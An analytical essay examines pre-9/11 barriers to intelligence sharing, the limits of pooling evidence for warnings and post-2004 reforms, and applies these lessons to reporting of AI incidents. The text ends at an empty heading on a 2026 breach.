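Attorney General Janet Reno's procedures of July 1995 regulated contact nationwide between prosecutors and FBI agents working on intelligence investigations. Prosecutors could advise agents on how to keep a prosecution possible, but they could not direct the intelligence work. If agents found facts that reasonably indicated a significant federal crime, they had to tell the Criminal Division. OIPR had wanted to decide what information agents passed to prosecutors, but the officials who drafted the procedures refused. Grewe stresses that the procedures did not apply to information the CIA or NSA had collected and did not limit what one FBI agent could tell another.

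In practice the FBI behaved as if OIPR had won. Agents kept asking OIPR for permission they did not need, and it usually advised them not to contact the Criminal Division. According to the 9/11 Commission, OIPR also threatened to stop taking the FBI's applications to the court if it could not control the flow of information. The official who led a 1997 review concluded that both the FBI and OIPR were ignoring Reno's procedures. His group considered having her reissue them, but saw little point in a memorandum that only repeated them. Reviews in 1999, 2000 and 2001 found the same problem. In October and December 2000, Reno rejected proposals for reform because OIPR had not agreed to them.

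The FISA court then added its own restrictions. In December 1999, when officials feared attacks at the millennium, the government sought many new wiretaps on people linked to Bin Ladin, who was already under indictment. The court allowed them on the condition that no information from them be shared with prosecutors or agents on the Bin Ladin criminal cases without its permission. It dropped the condition in March 2000, after those wiretaps had ended. Later that year, OIPR told the court that earlier applications contained numerous errors, particularly about parallel criminal investigations. The court then reimposed the condition for all surveillance related to Bin Ladin.

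From November 2000, everyone who saw FISA material also had to sign a form acknowledging the limits. One FBI supervisor called the form "a contempt letter". The following month, a squad in the FBI's New York office appointed one agent to review the Bin Ladin wiretaps. He needed approval from the office's lawyers, the FBI's general counsel, OIPR and the court before he could tell a colleague what was in them. The court's orders, unlike the March memorandum, were in force in 2001, and agents began to apply them to FISA material that the orders did not cover.

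The NSA's caveats also began with the millennium alert. Reno approved surveillance of three people overseas, which needed no FISA warrant. Because the leads to these people had come from FISA wiretaps, she required a caveat on the resulting reports that barred anyone from showing them to criminal investigators or prosecutors without OIPR's permission. The NSA found it too complicated to identify which of its Bin Ladin reports came from this surveillance, so on 30 December 1999 it began marking all of them. In November 2000 it decided that the FISA court's new orders covered some of its other reports. It could not easily identify those either, so it put caveats on every counterterrorism report and required readers to ask its own general counsel for permission to share them.

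### Three decisions in the summer of 2001

Grewe finished the monograph in August 2004, a month after the Commission reported, but the government did not release it until June 2009 (Secrecy News, 2009). The monograph examines the three occasions in the summer of 2001 when officials questioned what they could share and with whom.

At the New York meeting on 11 June, the FBI analyst "Jane" told the *Cole* agents that "the wall" prevented her from saying more, but the actual obstacle was the caveat on the NSA's reports. Reno's order had never covered those reports, and they carried the caveat only because the NSA had put it on everything about Bin Ladin. The July 1995 procedures did not apply, because the NSA had collected the information and the people asking for it were agents, not prosecutors. The FISA court's orders did not apply either, since none of the information came from the wiretaps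 they covered. Jane could have asked OIPR for permission before or after the meeting, but she made no request until late August. The CIA's information about Mihdhar's visa and travels had no such caveat. The CIA analyst at the meeting could have shared it without considering the 1995 procedures, and he never went back to ask his superiors whether he could.

Jane restricted her August request to find Mihdhar to intelligence agents because it drew on the NSA reports. When the *Cole* agent asked to join the search, she refused, told him to destroy his copy of the request, and wrote that the FISA court had ordered the rules she was following. No order of the court covered this information. By then Jane had also requested and received permission to show the NSA material to criminal agents, but she did not tell him. She consulted the FBI's National Security Law Unit, which by her account advised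 that only intelligence agents could look for Mihdhar. Grewe disagrees, because the agent could have searched for Mihdhar under the existing *Cole* case without a new investigation or further permission. Grewe found "no legal barrier" to the agent having all the information and using it in the search. A prosecutor might later have had trouble using some of it in court, because that could reveal secret sources, but this did not prevent an agent from following it up.

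Before the Minneapolis agents sought a FISA warrant in the Moussaoui case, one of them had described similar facts to a local federal prosecutor as a hypothetical, and the prosecutor thought they were nearly enough for a criminal warrant. FBI headquarters disagreed. It then refused to let the agents open a criminal investigation alongside the intelligence one, because it thought this might make the FISA court less willing to grant a warrant. No law or procedure prohibited parallel investigations. The agents also wanted to approach the local prosecutors formally, and believed they needed OIPR's permission. The July 1995 procedures did require permission for this, but from the Criminal Division, and headquarters asked neither office. The agents needed no one's consent to telephone the Criminal Division directly. After headquarters gave up on the FISA warrant, there was no longer any reason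 to avoid the prosecutors, but witnesses said that nobody thought of going back to them.

The Federation of American Scientists' summary of the monograph quotes Grewe's conclusion that there was "no legal reason why the information could not have been shared". This is right about the law but slightly too strong about June, when Jane had reports marked with an official instruction and would have broken a rule by ignoring it. Grewe also had a possible conflict of interest, as a Commission employee assessing a document signed by Gorelick, one of its members. However, the reviews of 1999, 2000 and 2001 predate the Commission, and they also found that officials had misunderstood or ignored the July procedures.

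### Ashcroft's case against the 1995 documents

Ashcroft (2004), in *Testimony of Attorney General John Ashcroft*, called the wall the "single greatest structural cause" of the attacks and traced it to the documents of 1995. He had declassified the March memorandum for the hearing, quoted its statement that it went further than the law required, and told the commissioners that one of them had written it. Scruggs later recalled that one of the New York prosecutors had drafted it. Ashcroft testified that officials rejected a criminal warrant for Moussaoui's computer because they feared breaching the wall, and that the wall also led headquarters to keep the agents who knew most about the *Cole* attack out of the search for Mihdhar.

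Ashcroft's legal argument is weak. The March memorandum had no bearing on either example, and the July procedures did not cover the information about Mihdhar. Ashcroft's deputy, Larry Thompson, had reaffirmed those procedures on 6 August 2001, although he told the FBI to report evidence of any federal felony to the Criminal Division immediately. On the day Ashcroft testified, however, Reno told the commissioners that no restrictions applied to "the vast majority of counter-terrorism information", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fingers Point at an Intelligence ‘Wall’*. The newspaper also reported that several commissioners wanted to know whether the FBI and CIA were using the wall as an excuse for deeper failings.

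Ashcroft was more accurate about how people behaved. He spoke of agents who were "afraid to talk" and officials who feared a breach, and the record supports him. Jane turned the *Cole* agent away because she thought the rules required it, and headquarters worried about how the FISA court would react to a criminal case. A rule can discourage people from sharing information that it does not cover. If that effect was foreseeable, the people who misread the rule were not solely to blame.

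### Why officials went further than the rules

In the late 1990s, an agent who wanted to speak to a prosecutor had to judge whether the facts "reasonably indicate" a "significant federal crime", a standard that the Justice Department's inspector general thought vague. The agent also had to avoid even the appearance that prosecutors were directing the investigation, and a judge might decide months later that prosecutors had directed it. If the judge disapproved, the FBI could lose the wiretap or the evidence. The FBI's deputy director, Robert Bryant, had warned agents that too much sharing could be a "career stopper", and in March 2001 the FISA court banned an FBI supervisor over errors in applications. Agents who said nothing faced no comparable risk. Asking for permission was safe but slow, and under the New York squad's instructions it meant approaching four offices.

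In these conditions a cautious agent will share less than the rules allow, and colleagues who see this may conclude that the rules are stricter than they are. The 9/11 Commission describes a progression of this kind, in which agents came to believe, wrongly, that they could share no FISA information with criminal investigators, and then that they could share no intelligence at all, even if no FISA surveillance had been involved. Bryant himself thought that OIPR had to approve everything. These beliefs undermine any account that blames only Jane or the Minneapolis agents.

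Sales adds motives that have little to do with law. Agencies want influence with policymakers and freedom from interference, and they can lose both by sharing information, since another agency may take the credit or intrude on an operation. In one of his examples, the NSA stopped giving its intercepts of Bin Ladin's satellite telephone to the FBI agents and prosecutors investigating al Qaeda in New York, apparently to protect its sources and methods. The investigators then planned to build their own antennas in Palau and on Diego Garcia to pick up the same calls, and the NSA gave in. The law had not changed, but the investigators would have been able to intercept the calls themselves.

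Rivalry between agencies does not explain August 2001 very well, because Jane and the agent she turned away both worked for the FBI. Fear of a penalty explains it better. Sales also limits his argument to strategic intelligence, meaning what hostile powers can do and intend to do. He leaves out operational information, such as a plan to arrest a suspect, which he suspects agencies guard even more closely, though he does not try to show this.

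Over-compliance could be corrected. In 1996 the New York prosecutors, who had complained about the July procedures for months, met the other offices and went through specific examples. They realised that they had often misunderstood each other, and that they "could by and large accomplish" what they wanted. The following year Reno allowed FBI agents to contact the New York prosecutors directly in intelligence cases that had no FISA warrant, and Grewe found no further complaints from the prosecutors. General reminders did not help the FBI as a whole, but working through real cases with someone who had authority to interpret the rules helped in this one office.

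### The Patriot Act and the 2002 appeal

In October 2001 Congress passed the Patriot Act. Under section 218, the government had to certify that gathering foreign intelligence was "a significant purpose" of FISA surveillance, rather than "the purpose". Another provision allowed officers running FISA surveillance to consult law enforcement officers. In November the FISA court nonetheless imposed the 1995 procedures on every case before it for the first time. Ashcroft issued new procedures in March 2002 that let intelligence and law enforcement officers exchange information and advice freely. In May the FISA court's judges unanimously restored the ban on prosecutors directing surveillance, and required the FBI and Criminal Division to invite OIPR to their meetings. The government appealed to a higher court, which FISA had created in 1978 and which had never heard a case.

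The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review ruled for the government in *In re Sealed Case* (2002) and also found that FISA had never required the wall. The court based its reasoning on the statute's definitions. Foreign intelligence information includes what the government needs to protect the country against international terrorism, which FISA defines as violent or dangerous acts that break criminal law. Evidence that someone is preparing an attack is therefore both foreign intelligence and evidence of a crime. Prosecution is one way to protect the country, as a House committee had written in 1978, so a wiretap meant to produce evidence for a terrorism trial could satisfy the statute's original wording. Earlier appeal courts had assumed otherwise, but in the FISA cases the court discussed, those courts had upheld the use of the evidence anyway and had not needed to examine the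 assumption.

When Congress required a "significant" intelligence purpose in the Patriot Act, it accepted a distinction between intelligence and prosecution that the judges thought the 1978 law had not made. They concluded that the government could therefore no longer use FISA solely to punish a past crime, even an act of terrorism. They expected this to make little practical difference, since the government seldom knows at the start of surveillance whether it will prosecute.

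It would be unfair to judge the officials of 2001 by this ruling. The government was the only party to the case, although civil liberties groups and defence lawyers filed briefs against it, and the judges found no sign that anyone had made its main argument to a court or to Congress before. Justice Department reformers had considered an appeal in late 2000 but thought it dangerous, partly because one of the judges who might hear it had expressed doubts about whether FISA was constitutional. Grewe doubts that any real reform was possible before the attacks. The primary purpose test was therefore effectively law in 2001. It limited prosecutors' role in FISA surveillance but did not stop the CIA from telling the FBI about a visa.

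The Court of Review also thought the test created "perverse organizational incentives", because it punished cooperation. It noted testimony that the FISA court's requirements, "whether correctly understood or not", might have contributed to the missed opportunities of 2001. The Congressional Research Service (2007) described agreement in Washington that "real or perceived walls" had to come down, but added that nobody could prove the agencies would have discovered the plot without the walls. The Federation of American Scientists concludes from the monograph that if the law was not the problem, changing it may not be the solution. That underrates repeal, which removes the rule that people are afraid of breaking, though it does not give them a reason to share. Other restrictions also survived the Patriot Act, and Sales (2010), in *Mending Walls*, names the National Security Act of 1947 and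 the Privacy Act among the laws that could still limit exchanges.

### Six kinds of barrier

The word "barrier" covers at least six different obstacles in this history. Each needs its own remedy, and a claim that the law stops AI companies from sharing warnings could refer to any of them.

| Barrier | Example from 2001 or the years before | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Court rules restricted the sharing of evidence that prosecutors had presented to a grand jury | A change in the law, which Congress made in 2001 |
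| Permission that someone must request | Jane needed OIPR's agreement to show the NSA reports to the *Cole* agents in June | A request and a prompt answer |
| Mistaken belief in a prohibition | Jane told a *Cole* agent in August that the wall kept him out of the search for Mihdhar | Advice from someone who knows both the rules and the facts |
| Precautionary over-marking | The NSA put caveats on all its counterterrorism reports because sorting them was too hard | Sorting the reports, or writing them so that most readers can see them |
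| No duty to share | The CIA analyst at the June meeting volunteered nothing about Mihdhar's visa | A duty that falls on a particular person |
| Penalties for sharing and none for silence | FBI agents heard that too much sharing could end their careers | Protection for people who share in good faith, and consequences for withholding |

In its plain form, the barrier premise requires a law that prohibited sharing. The rule on grand jury evidence was such a prohibition, but that evidence played no part in the three decisions that Grewe examined. The rule covered only the small fraction of material that had gone before a grand jury, though some FBI field offices interpreted it so broadly that it could have applied to much of an investigation. The FISA court's orders of 2000 fall between a prohibition and a permission, because criminal agents could see the Bin Ladin wiretaps only if the court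 agreed. These orders are the best evidence that the law did restrict sharing in 2001. The barrier premise would be much stronger if an important clue had come from one of those wiretaps.

Several of these obstacles were present at the June meeting. Because of the NSA's over-marking, Jane needed permission to share its reports. She did not ask for it, and the CIA analyst had no duty to supply what she left out. Section 218 would have weakened the original reason for the caveats, but someone at the NSA would still have had to remove them, and the CIA analyst could still have said nothing.

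Agencies kept over-marking information after the wall was removed. According to Sales, the government later had nearly 60 categories of information that was sensitive but not classified, and in 2006 more than half of the agencies told congressional auditors they had trouble sharing it. As a remedy, the 9/11 Commission had proposed in 2004 that agencies separate the facts in an intelligence report from the details of how they had obtained them, so that as many people as possible could read the facts and ask for more. It objected to the "need to know" rule because the rule works only if someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. The NSA could not have known in January 2000 that agents investigating a later bombing would need its reports on Mihdhar.

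Creating a duty to share may not be enough either. The July 1995 procedures required both the FBI and OIPR to tell the Criminal Division about evidence of a significant crime. They neglected this duty for six years, through three critical reviews, and Grewe mentions no one who was penalized for it. Sales would therefore change individual officials' incentives, for example by paying analysts bounties for sharing and clarifying the rules on what they may share.

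## Whether pooling evidence produces a warning

The inference premise is that someone who put the separate pieces of evidence together would see the danger. This looks obvious after a disaster, because investigators know which pieces to pick out. Before the disaster, an analyst has the same pieces mixed in with thousands of others and does not know what event they relate to.

### Signals and noise

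The historian Roberta Wohlstetter described this problem in her 1962 book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*. She used "signal" for a piece of evidence that points to a particular danger, and "noise" for the surrounding evidence that is irrelevant or misleading. The 9/11 Commission quoted her remark that after the event a signal is "always crystal clear", but beforehand it is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". In late 1941 American officials had excellent intelligence that Japan was about to attack, and they thought the most likely target was Southeast Asia. They had also intercepted messages showing Japanese interest in Hawaii, but their importance became clear only in retrospect.

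Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was, once one knows that it happened. Richard Clarke told the Commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens or probably hundreds of thousands of warnings. FAA analysts considered a "suicide hijacking operation" in August 1999. They had a sensible reason for judging it unlikely, since dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners, which the analysts took to be al Qaeda's aim.

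But whether a fact counts as noise depends partly on what questions people have already asked. Since Pearl Harbor, American intelligence agencies had developed a method for avoiding surprise, in which they imagined how an enemy might attack, worked out the signs of such an attack, collected intelligence on them, and prepared defences. The Commission found that, except for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, nobody had regularly applied this method to al Qaeda. Anyone who had worked through an attack by airliner would soon have seen that it required a suicide operative able to fly a large jet. Flight training would then have been one of the signs to look for, and the arrest of Moussaoui, a flight student, would have matched it.

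This partly answers Wohlstetter. The Commission knew which attack to work backwards from. An agency that worked backwards from every plausible attack would have a very long list of signs, most of which would usually have innocent explanations.

### Betts and Posner on the limits of reorganisation

Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, doubted that governments can prevent intelligence failures by reorganising. He argued that evidence is too ambiguous and judgement too ambivalent for certainty, and that reforms designed to prevent failure weaken over time. He put most of the blame for major failures on leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, rather than on analysts who overlook relevant data. The usual remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate or merging agencies, take time that leaders do not have or create new problems while solving old ones.

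Betts records in his notes that Israel's military command thought an Arab attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when the attack came. The chief of staff, David Elazar, was wrong in May and lost credibility with his intelligence officers, and in October he could not persuade his colleagues although he was right. Past failures also don't point to one consistent correction. Before the October war, officials ignored fresh indicators because they contradicted finished analysis, but in the Cyprus crisis of 1974 American decision-makers made the opposite mistake and relied on the latest raw reports. Even a correct warning can look like a false alarm if the enemy learns of it and calls off the attack.

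Betts shows that some intelligence failures will always occur, but pooling evidence could still make them rarer. His examples are also mostly wars between states, where analysts had to judge what a government intended. A plot by a few men with passports and plane tickets may leave evidence that is easier to interpret.

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, published "The 9/11 Report: A Dissent" in *The New York Times* in August 2004 and later expanded it into a book. *U.S. Intelligence Organization and Policy* (2008), a review of his work in the *Alberta Law Review*, summarises his argument. Agencies' information is incomplete and scattered, but even an analyst who has all of it may be able to interpret it in several ways, and more information allows more interpretations. People in an organisation also tend to converge on one view, because anyone who dissents and is wrong takes the blame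 alone instead of sharing it with everybody else. Posner therefore thought that centralising intelligence would produce a single consensus. He preferred several agencies working on overlapping information, with a coordinator to make sure they dealt with one another.

This is an objection to central control more than to pooling. Posner held that agencies could share information without centralising, and two rival teams could study the same pool. But he was more pessimistic about prevention in general. According to *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks* (Anderson, 2005), Posner concluded that the limits on what anyone could do to prevent such attacks were strong and "probably already reached".

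### A worked example

Simple arithmetic helps to show when combining clues works. The numbers here are illustrative and describe no real case.

Suppose 1 person in 1,000 in some group is plotting an attack, so the odds that any one member is a plotter are 1 to 999. A clue's likelihood ratio is how many times more common the clue is among plotters than among everyone else. Multiplying the odds by this ratio updates them to account for the clue. Suppose three agencies each hold one clue about the same man in the group, with ratios of 5, 8 and 10. The strongest clue alone gives odds of 10 to 999, a probability of about 1 per cent, and no agency would do much about that.

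Now suppose the clues are independent, meaning that among plotters, and separately among innocent people, having one does not change a person's chance of having the others. The ratios then multiply to 400, so the odds become 400 to 999 and the probability is 400 divided by 1,399, or about 29 per cent. If the agencies acted on every case like this, they would have about five false alarms for every two true ones.

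| What the analyst has | Combined ratio | Probability of a plot | False alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clue | 1 | 0.1% | 999 |
| First clue only | 5 | 0.5% | 200 |
| Second clue only | 8 | 0.8% | 125 |
| Third clue only | 10 | 1% | 100 |
| All three, independent | 400 | 29% | 2.5 |
| All three, largely overlapping | 30 | 3% | 33 |
| All three, with a 1 in 10 chance that they concern one man | Not a single ratio | 4% | 26 |

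Suppose that 100 people in a population of 100,000 are plotters, and that three clues turn up in 50, 40 and 50 per cent of plotters and in 10, 5 and 5 per cent of everyone else. The agency with the best clue, the third, has a list of about 5,045 names, including 50 plotters. The pooled list of people with all three clues has 35 names, 10 of them plotters. Investigators could look into 35 people properly, and this is the best argument for pooling. But the list misses the other 90 plotters, who did not leave all three clues. Requiring only two clues would catch more plotters but also bring back many of the false alarms.

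The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. If 1 person in 100,000 were a plotter, the same three clues would give a probability of only about 0.4 per cent. Nobody knows the starting figure for a kind of attack that has never happened.

Correlation between the clues can undo most of the gain. If three agencies' reports all come from one informant, the true probability is still about 1 per cent, but an analyst who did not know the reports shared a source would calculate 29 per cent. In the milder case shown in the table, once the analyst knows the third clue, the second only doubles the odds and the first multiplies them by 1.5, for a combined factor of 30 from all three. Dependence can occasionally help, since two facts that are each common among innocent people may rarely occur together in the same innocent person.

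Pooling reports without the doubts about them can make a bad source look better. Something like this happened in the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons. The WMD Commission, which officially investigated that failure, described in its chapter *Information Sharing* (2005) how early doubts about "Curveball", an informant whose claims about Iraqi biological weapons were false, did not circulate widely among analysts. Because of poor information systems, the agencies also failed to withdraw another source's reports after discovering that he was a fabricator. The commission did not regard sharing as central to the Iraq failure.

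Analysts also have to know that the clues concern the same person. If they see no connection, they have three separate files, each at 1 per cent or below. Suppose they think there is a 1 in 10 chance that all three clues are about one man, and that otherwise only the strongest clue is about him. The probability is then a tenth of 29 per cent plus nine-tenths of 1 per cent, or about 4 per cent. A passport number confirming that all three clues were about him would raise it from 4 to 29 per cent, so an identifier can raise the probability as much as another clue would. People comparing reports of AI incidents would need something similar, such as the model version or the account involved, to tell whether three odd events had one cause.

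### Dahl's evidence on foiled plots

A single precise clue can raise the probability more than several vague ones combined. In the same example, a clue with a likelihood ratio of 2,000, perhaps a reliable informant's account of the plan, would raise the probability from 0.1 per cent to 67 per cent without any pooling.

Most foiled plots seem to have failed because authorities obtained exact information about them. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, collected 176 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and October 2010. Police, intelligence or security services, or others outside the group, stopped 128 of them, including 89 that were planned in the United States or aimed at targets there. Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public played a part in 66 of those 89. Intercepted communications contributed to 11, chance encounters with police to eight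 and intelligence from overseas to seven, with some plots counted in more than one category. Dahl concluded that authorities usually stop plots through such exact information, and seldom because an analyst links subtle clues.

In January 2006, for instance, a clerk in an electronics shop saw a customer's video of men firing what looked like automatic rifles and chanting, and called the police. Local officers sent a copy to state officials and then to the FBI, which placed two informants in the group and watched it for 15 months. Five of the six men arrested were later convicted of conspiring to kill soldiers at the Fort Dix army base. Stopping the plot depended on the local police passing the video on, but nobody had to infer the plot from scattered fragments.

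Dahl acknowledges that he studied only plots that failed, so he cannot say whether informants and tips were just as common in plots that succeeded. He gave another reason for caution in an earlier Belfer Center brief, *Preventing Terrorist Attacks* (2008). None of the groups recently caught was al Qaeda's "first team", and amateurs who take their training video to a shop are easier to catch than the 2001 hijackers were. But *The 9/11 Commission Report: A Former CIA Officer's Perspective* (2004) reaches much the same diagnosis for the hijackers, tracing the failure mainly to the CIA's lack of spies inside al Qaeda.

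Dahl also found that the effect of a warning depends on whether the people who receive it are willing to act. In 1993 the FBI and its partners failed to prevent the first World Trade Center bombing, but a few months later, without having been reorganised, they stopped a plot to bomb the United Nations headquarters and two New York tunnels. The bombing had made senior officials willing to listen, and the FBI had an informant among the plotters. Dahl's 2013 book compares failures with successes, which partly answers the objection about selection. According to a summary by START, a terrorism research consortium, the book concludes that precise tactical intelligence works when decision-makers are willing to act on it. Dahl (2021) updated this work in *Assessing the Effectiveness of the Department of Homeland Security*, counting 230 unsuccessful plots in the United States since 2001 and crediting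 traditional law enforcement with stopping the vast majority.

### The reply from Mihdhar and Hazmi

Defenders of the inference premise can answer that the most important evidence of 2001 was specific. The CIA knew who Mihdhar and Hazmi were and had reason to think they might be in the United States. That was enough to make the two men worth finding, even if nobody imagined airliners as weapons. The 9/11 Commission noted that both men used their true names in the United States, and it thought the FBI could have detained them.

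The FBI analyst "Mary" saw what the evidence meant three weeks before the attacks, so its significance was not apparent only in hindsight. The clues could also be linked by the men's names, which appeared in airline, visa and immigration records. The case therefore supports a limited form of the premise. Pooling the evidence would have identified two dangerous men, but not what they planned to do. To learn more, investigators would have had to watch or question them.

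### Sharing after 2004

The years after the Commission's report are a rough test of the premise. If the separation of evidence had been the main obstacle to warnings, pooling the evidence should have produced more of them.

The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 ordered the creation of an Information Sharing Environment, a set of policies, standards and technologies for passing terrorism information between federal agencies, states, cities, tribes and private companies. The act gave the job to a programme manager, but gave overlapping duties to two other officials. A member of the council overseeing the work called its first product "a plan to make a plan". The WMD Commission described the programme manager's role as only advisory, with no budget or executive authority over the programmes involved.

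Progress was slow. A task force of former officials and technology executives said in the Markle Foundation's *Mobilizing Information to Prevent Terrorism* (2006) that far more information was moving than a few years earlier, but that systematic, trusted sharing was still "more of an aspiration than a reality". It blamed turf wars, unclear authority and fading commitment. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had added information sharing to its list of high-risk government activities in January 2005. In *Establishing Effective Mechanisms for Sharing and Managing Terrorism-Related Information*, GAO said it did so because of serious difficulty in analysing and sharing key information. By 2008, according to the Center for Public Integrity, GAO was asking for a clearer definition of what the Information Sharing Environment covered and a way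 to measure its performance.

GAO took the subject off the list in February 2017, citing significant progress in sharing at home and abroad. The government had completed nine action items, though GAO noted in *Terrorism-Related Information Sharing* that some risk remained. In *Counterterrorism* (2023), GAO reported that the Environment was still unfinished, with some of the 16 priority objectives from a 2013 plan still open. GAO also found that since 2017 there had been no programme manager to assess the projects' effects, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Conflicting laws had helped to delay a new appointment, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog says counterterrorism information sharing system needs program manager*.

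So the removal in 2017 is decent evidence that agencies were sharing more, but we can learn little from it about whether they were detecting more plots, which is what matters for the inference premise. For the next six years, there was no programme manager to investigate that.

### Two attacks in 2009

On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian, tried to blow up Northwest Airlines Flight 253 as it approached Detroit. His device caught fire but did not explode, and passengers and crew restrained him.

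Five weeks earlier, his father had told American embassy officials in Nigeria that he feared his son had come under the influence of extremists and planned to travel to Yemen. The government also had reports that al Qaeda's branch in Yemen was planning attacks, and fragments of intelligence about an unnamed person who was probably Abdulmutallab. The White House (2010) stated in the summary of its review that analysts at the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center, which Congress had set up to bring such intelligence together, could see all of this, but none of them connected it. The review concluded that a lack of information sharing did not appear to have contributed to the failure, and that agencies had largely overcome the barriers to sharing that existed in 2001.

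The failure had causes similar to the difficulties in the worked example. The evidence was fragmentary and mixed in with a large volume of other material, and some of it only partly identified the man. The State Department believed he had no valid visa because his name had been misspelled. Most analysts working on the group worried about attacks in Yemen. No agency took responsibility for following the threat to the end.

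The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) listed 14 points of failure, at least three of which concern sharing. The CIA did not send some reports to all of its own offices that needed them. It held back a key report until after the attack, and the Committee thought that officers elsewhere might have made the connection if they had seen it. An FBI analyst could not open relevant reports in the Bureau's own systems because her computer profile was misconfigured.

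Two of the Committee's members, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, rejected the official position that 2009 was unlike 2001. Both had served on the Joint Inquiry, and they recognised some of the same systemic errors. But they also wrote that the CIA and the Center each had access to all the relevant reporting and that either could have connected it. They chiefly criticised the Center for not believing it was solely responsible for doing so. The two reviews therefore agree that the evidence was already together in at least two places and did not lead to a warning.

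The Committee also thought the State Department could have revoked the visa on its own. Embassy officers had reported suspected "involvement with Yemeni-based extremists", but the department relied on the intelligence agencies to decide who belonged on a watchlist. A system for pooling evidence can give each contributor a reason to wait for somebody else to decide. The Committee admitted that it had the benefit of hindsight. Officials repeatedly told it that these reports were among thousands and that other threats had seemed more pressing.

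Seven weeks earlier, Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, had shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood, an army base in Texas. An FBI-led task force in San Diego had intercepted emails from Hasan to Anwar al-Aulaqi, a radical preacher in Yemen, and sent some of them to a task force in Washington. An investigator there checked Hasan's military file, found favourable evaluations and took the matter no further. The evaluations left out that army colleagues had heard Hasan defend violent extremism. The Senate's homeland security committee concluded in 2011 that the FBI and the Defense Department together had enough information to detect his radicalisation, but had failed to understand that information or act on it.

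Fort Hood is better evidence for pooling than the airline attempt. Hasan's emails could be explained as research and his colleagues' worries as a dispute about a difficult officer, but someone who had both would have found those explanations harder to accept. However, the San Diego task force thought the Washington inquiry was thin and did not insist on a better one, so missing information was only part of the reason Hasan was not stopped.

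### Fusion centres

Fusion centres, which GAO's *Information Sharing* (2011) describes as a collaboration between states and federal agencies, were supposed to pass local information up and federal warnings down. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined 13 months of the centres' reports to the Department of Homeland Security from 2009 and 2010. In October 2012 it said it could find none that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped disrupt an active plot. Many of the reports were late or of poor quality, and some contained information about Americans that the department should not have kept. The department could only estimate that it had spent between $289 million and $1.4 billion on the centres.

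The department and the centres' supporters objected that the investigators had ignored much of what the centres did, including helping with particular investigations and passing federal intelligence to local police. That is a fair complaint, but the reports were the part of the system designed to turn many small local observations into warnings, and the part most like a central office for AI incident reports. Dahl's cases suggest that local police matter a great deal when one of them has a specific tip, while the Subcommittee's findings suggest that asking for a steady supply of reports, whether or not anyone has a tip, mostly produces reports that aren't useful.

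### What the reforms cost

Wider access made large leaks possible. The WMD Commission had warned in 2005 that adding many more users to a shared network without good controls could expose intelligence sources. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 State Department cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports and gave them to WikiLeaks. The department had put its cables on a military network as part of the post-2001 drive to share more, and it temporarily cut that connection after the leak. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard technician who maintained computer networks, turned out to have been posting classified reports in online chat groups.

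Sharing can endanger an informant even if nothing leaks to the public. According to the former CIA officer's article, al Qaeda cells often consisted of a few close friends or relatives, so readers of a detailed report could work out who had talked. The CIA's partial solution for threat reports was a "tear line", an unclassified version at the end that police officers and airline staff could read. The former officer wanted one in nearly every report and favoured more sharing despite these worries.

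In 2006 the Markle task force found that the government had not issued clear general guidelines for handling information about identifiable people. It proposed letting officials see data only for an authorised use, and keeping audit records that nobody could alter. These measures would cost money to run, but they would make misuse easier to prove and help catch anyone copying documents in bulk.

Of the drawbacks of pooling evidence, overload most directly affects inference. Several analysts in the Abdulmutallab case said they could not search the mass of terrorism reporting while keeping up with their daily work. They had to consult several databases, and the Center depended on its staff's memory to link one report with another. Adding more reports to such a system makes it more likely to contain the right one, but also makes it harder for anyone to get to that report and read it.

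### Evidence that the reforms helped

Some evidence suggests that sharing does help. Carafano, Zuckerman and McNeill (2011), in *39 Terror Plots Foiled Since 9/11*, a study for the conservative Heritage Foundation, credited the foiling of 39 plots overwhelmingly to the Bush administration's policies on information sharing and intelligence gathering. Breslow (2013), in *When "Top Secret America" Could Not Connect the Dots*, noted that a later Heritage count reached 50, and listed four cases in which attackers had succeeded or come dangerously close. But the Heritage argument treats sharing and gathering as one policy, and a new informant can stop a plot even if agencies share no more than before.

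Counts of foiled plots are also a poor measure. Dahl's collection has 121 plots from after the 2001 attacks and 55 from the longer period before, but the FBI was looking much harder after 2001, and more people may have been plotting. Some plots were little more than talk. Researchers at Syracuse University found that in the five years after the attacks, only about one in five cases against people identified as international terrorists ended in a conviction. Outsiders also can't check the White House's 2010 statement that analysts had prevented many attacks the public would never hear about.

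The case of Najibullah Zazi is more persuasive. Zazi, an Afghan immigrant who had trained in Pakistan, was preparing to bomb the New York subway in September 2009. Dahl attributes his arrest to a combination of several kinds of intelligence and investigation, in which overseas intelligence was apparently crucial. That intelligence reached domestic investigators in time, unlike the information about Mihdhar's visa. The lead was also unusually specific, because Zazi had emailed an al Qaeda contact to ask about mixing explosives. Three months later, the same agencies had vaguer evidence about Abdulmutallab and did not stop him from boarding his flight.

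## Who held the evidence in the AI incidents of 2026

In most of the AI incidents that became public in 2026, a single developer held nearly all the evidence and had not noticed it. The premise that several bodies each hold part of the evidence therefore fits few of these incidents.

A warning can be late because nobody detected the event, nobody could trace it to a particular model, or the people who traced it decided not to tell anyone or did not know whom to tell. Pooling evidence helps most with tracing, because one body may hold a clue that another lacks, but it helps little when nobody has detected the event.

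### The Hugging Face breach

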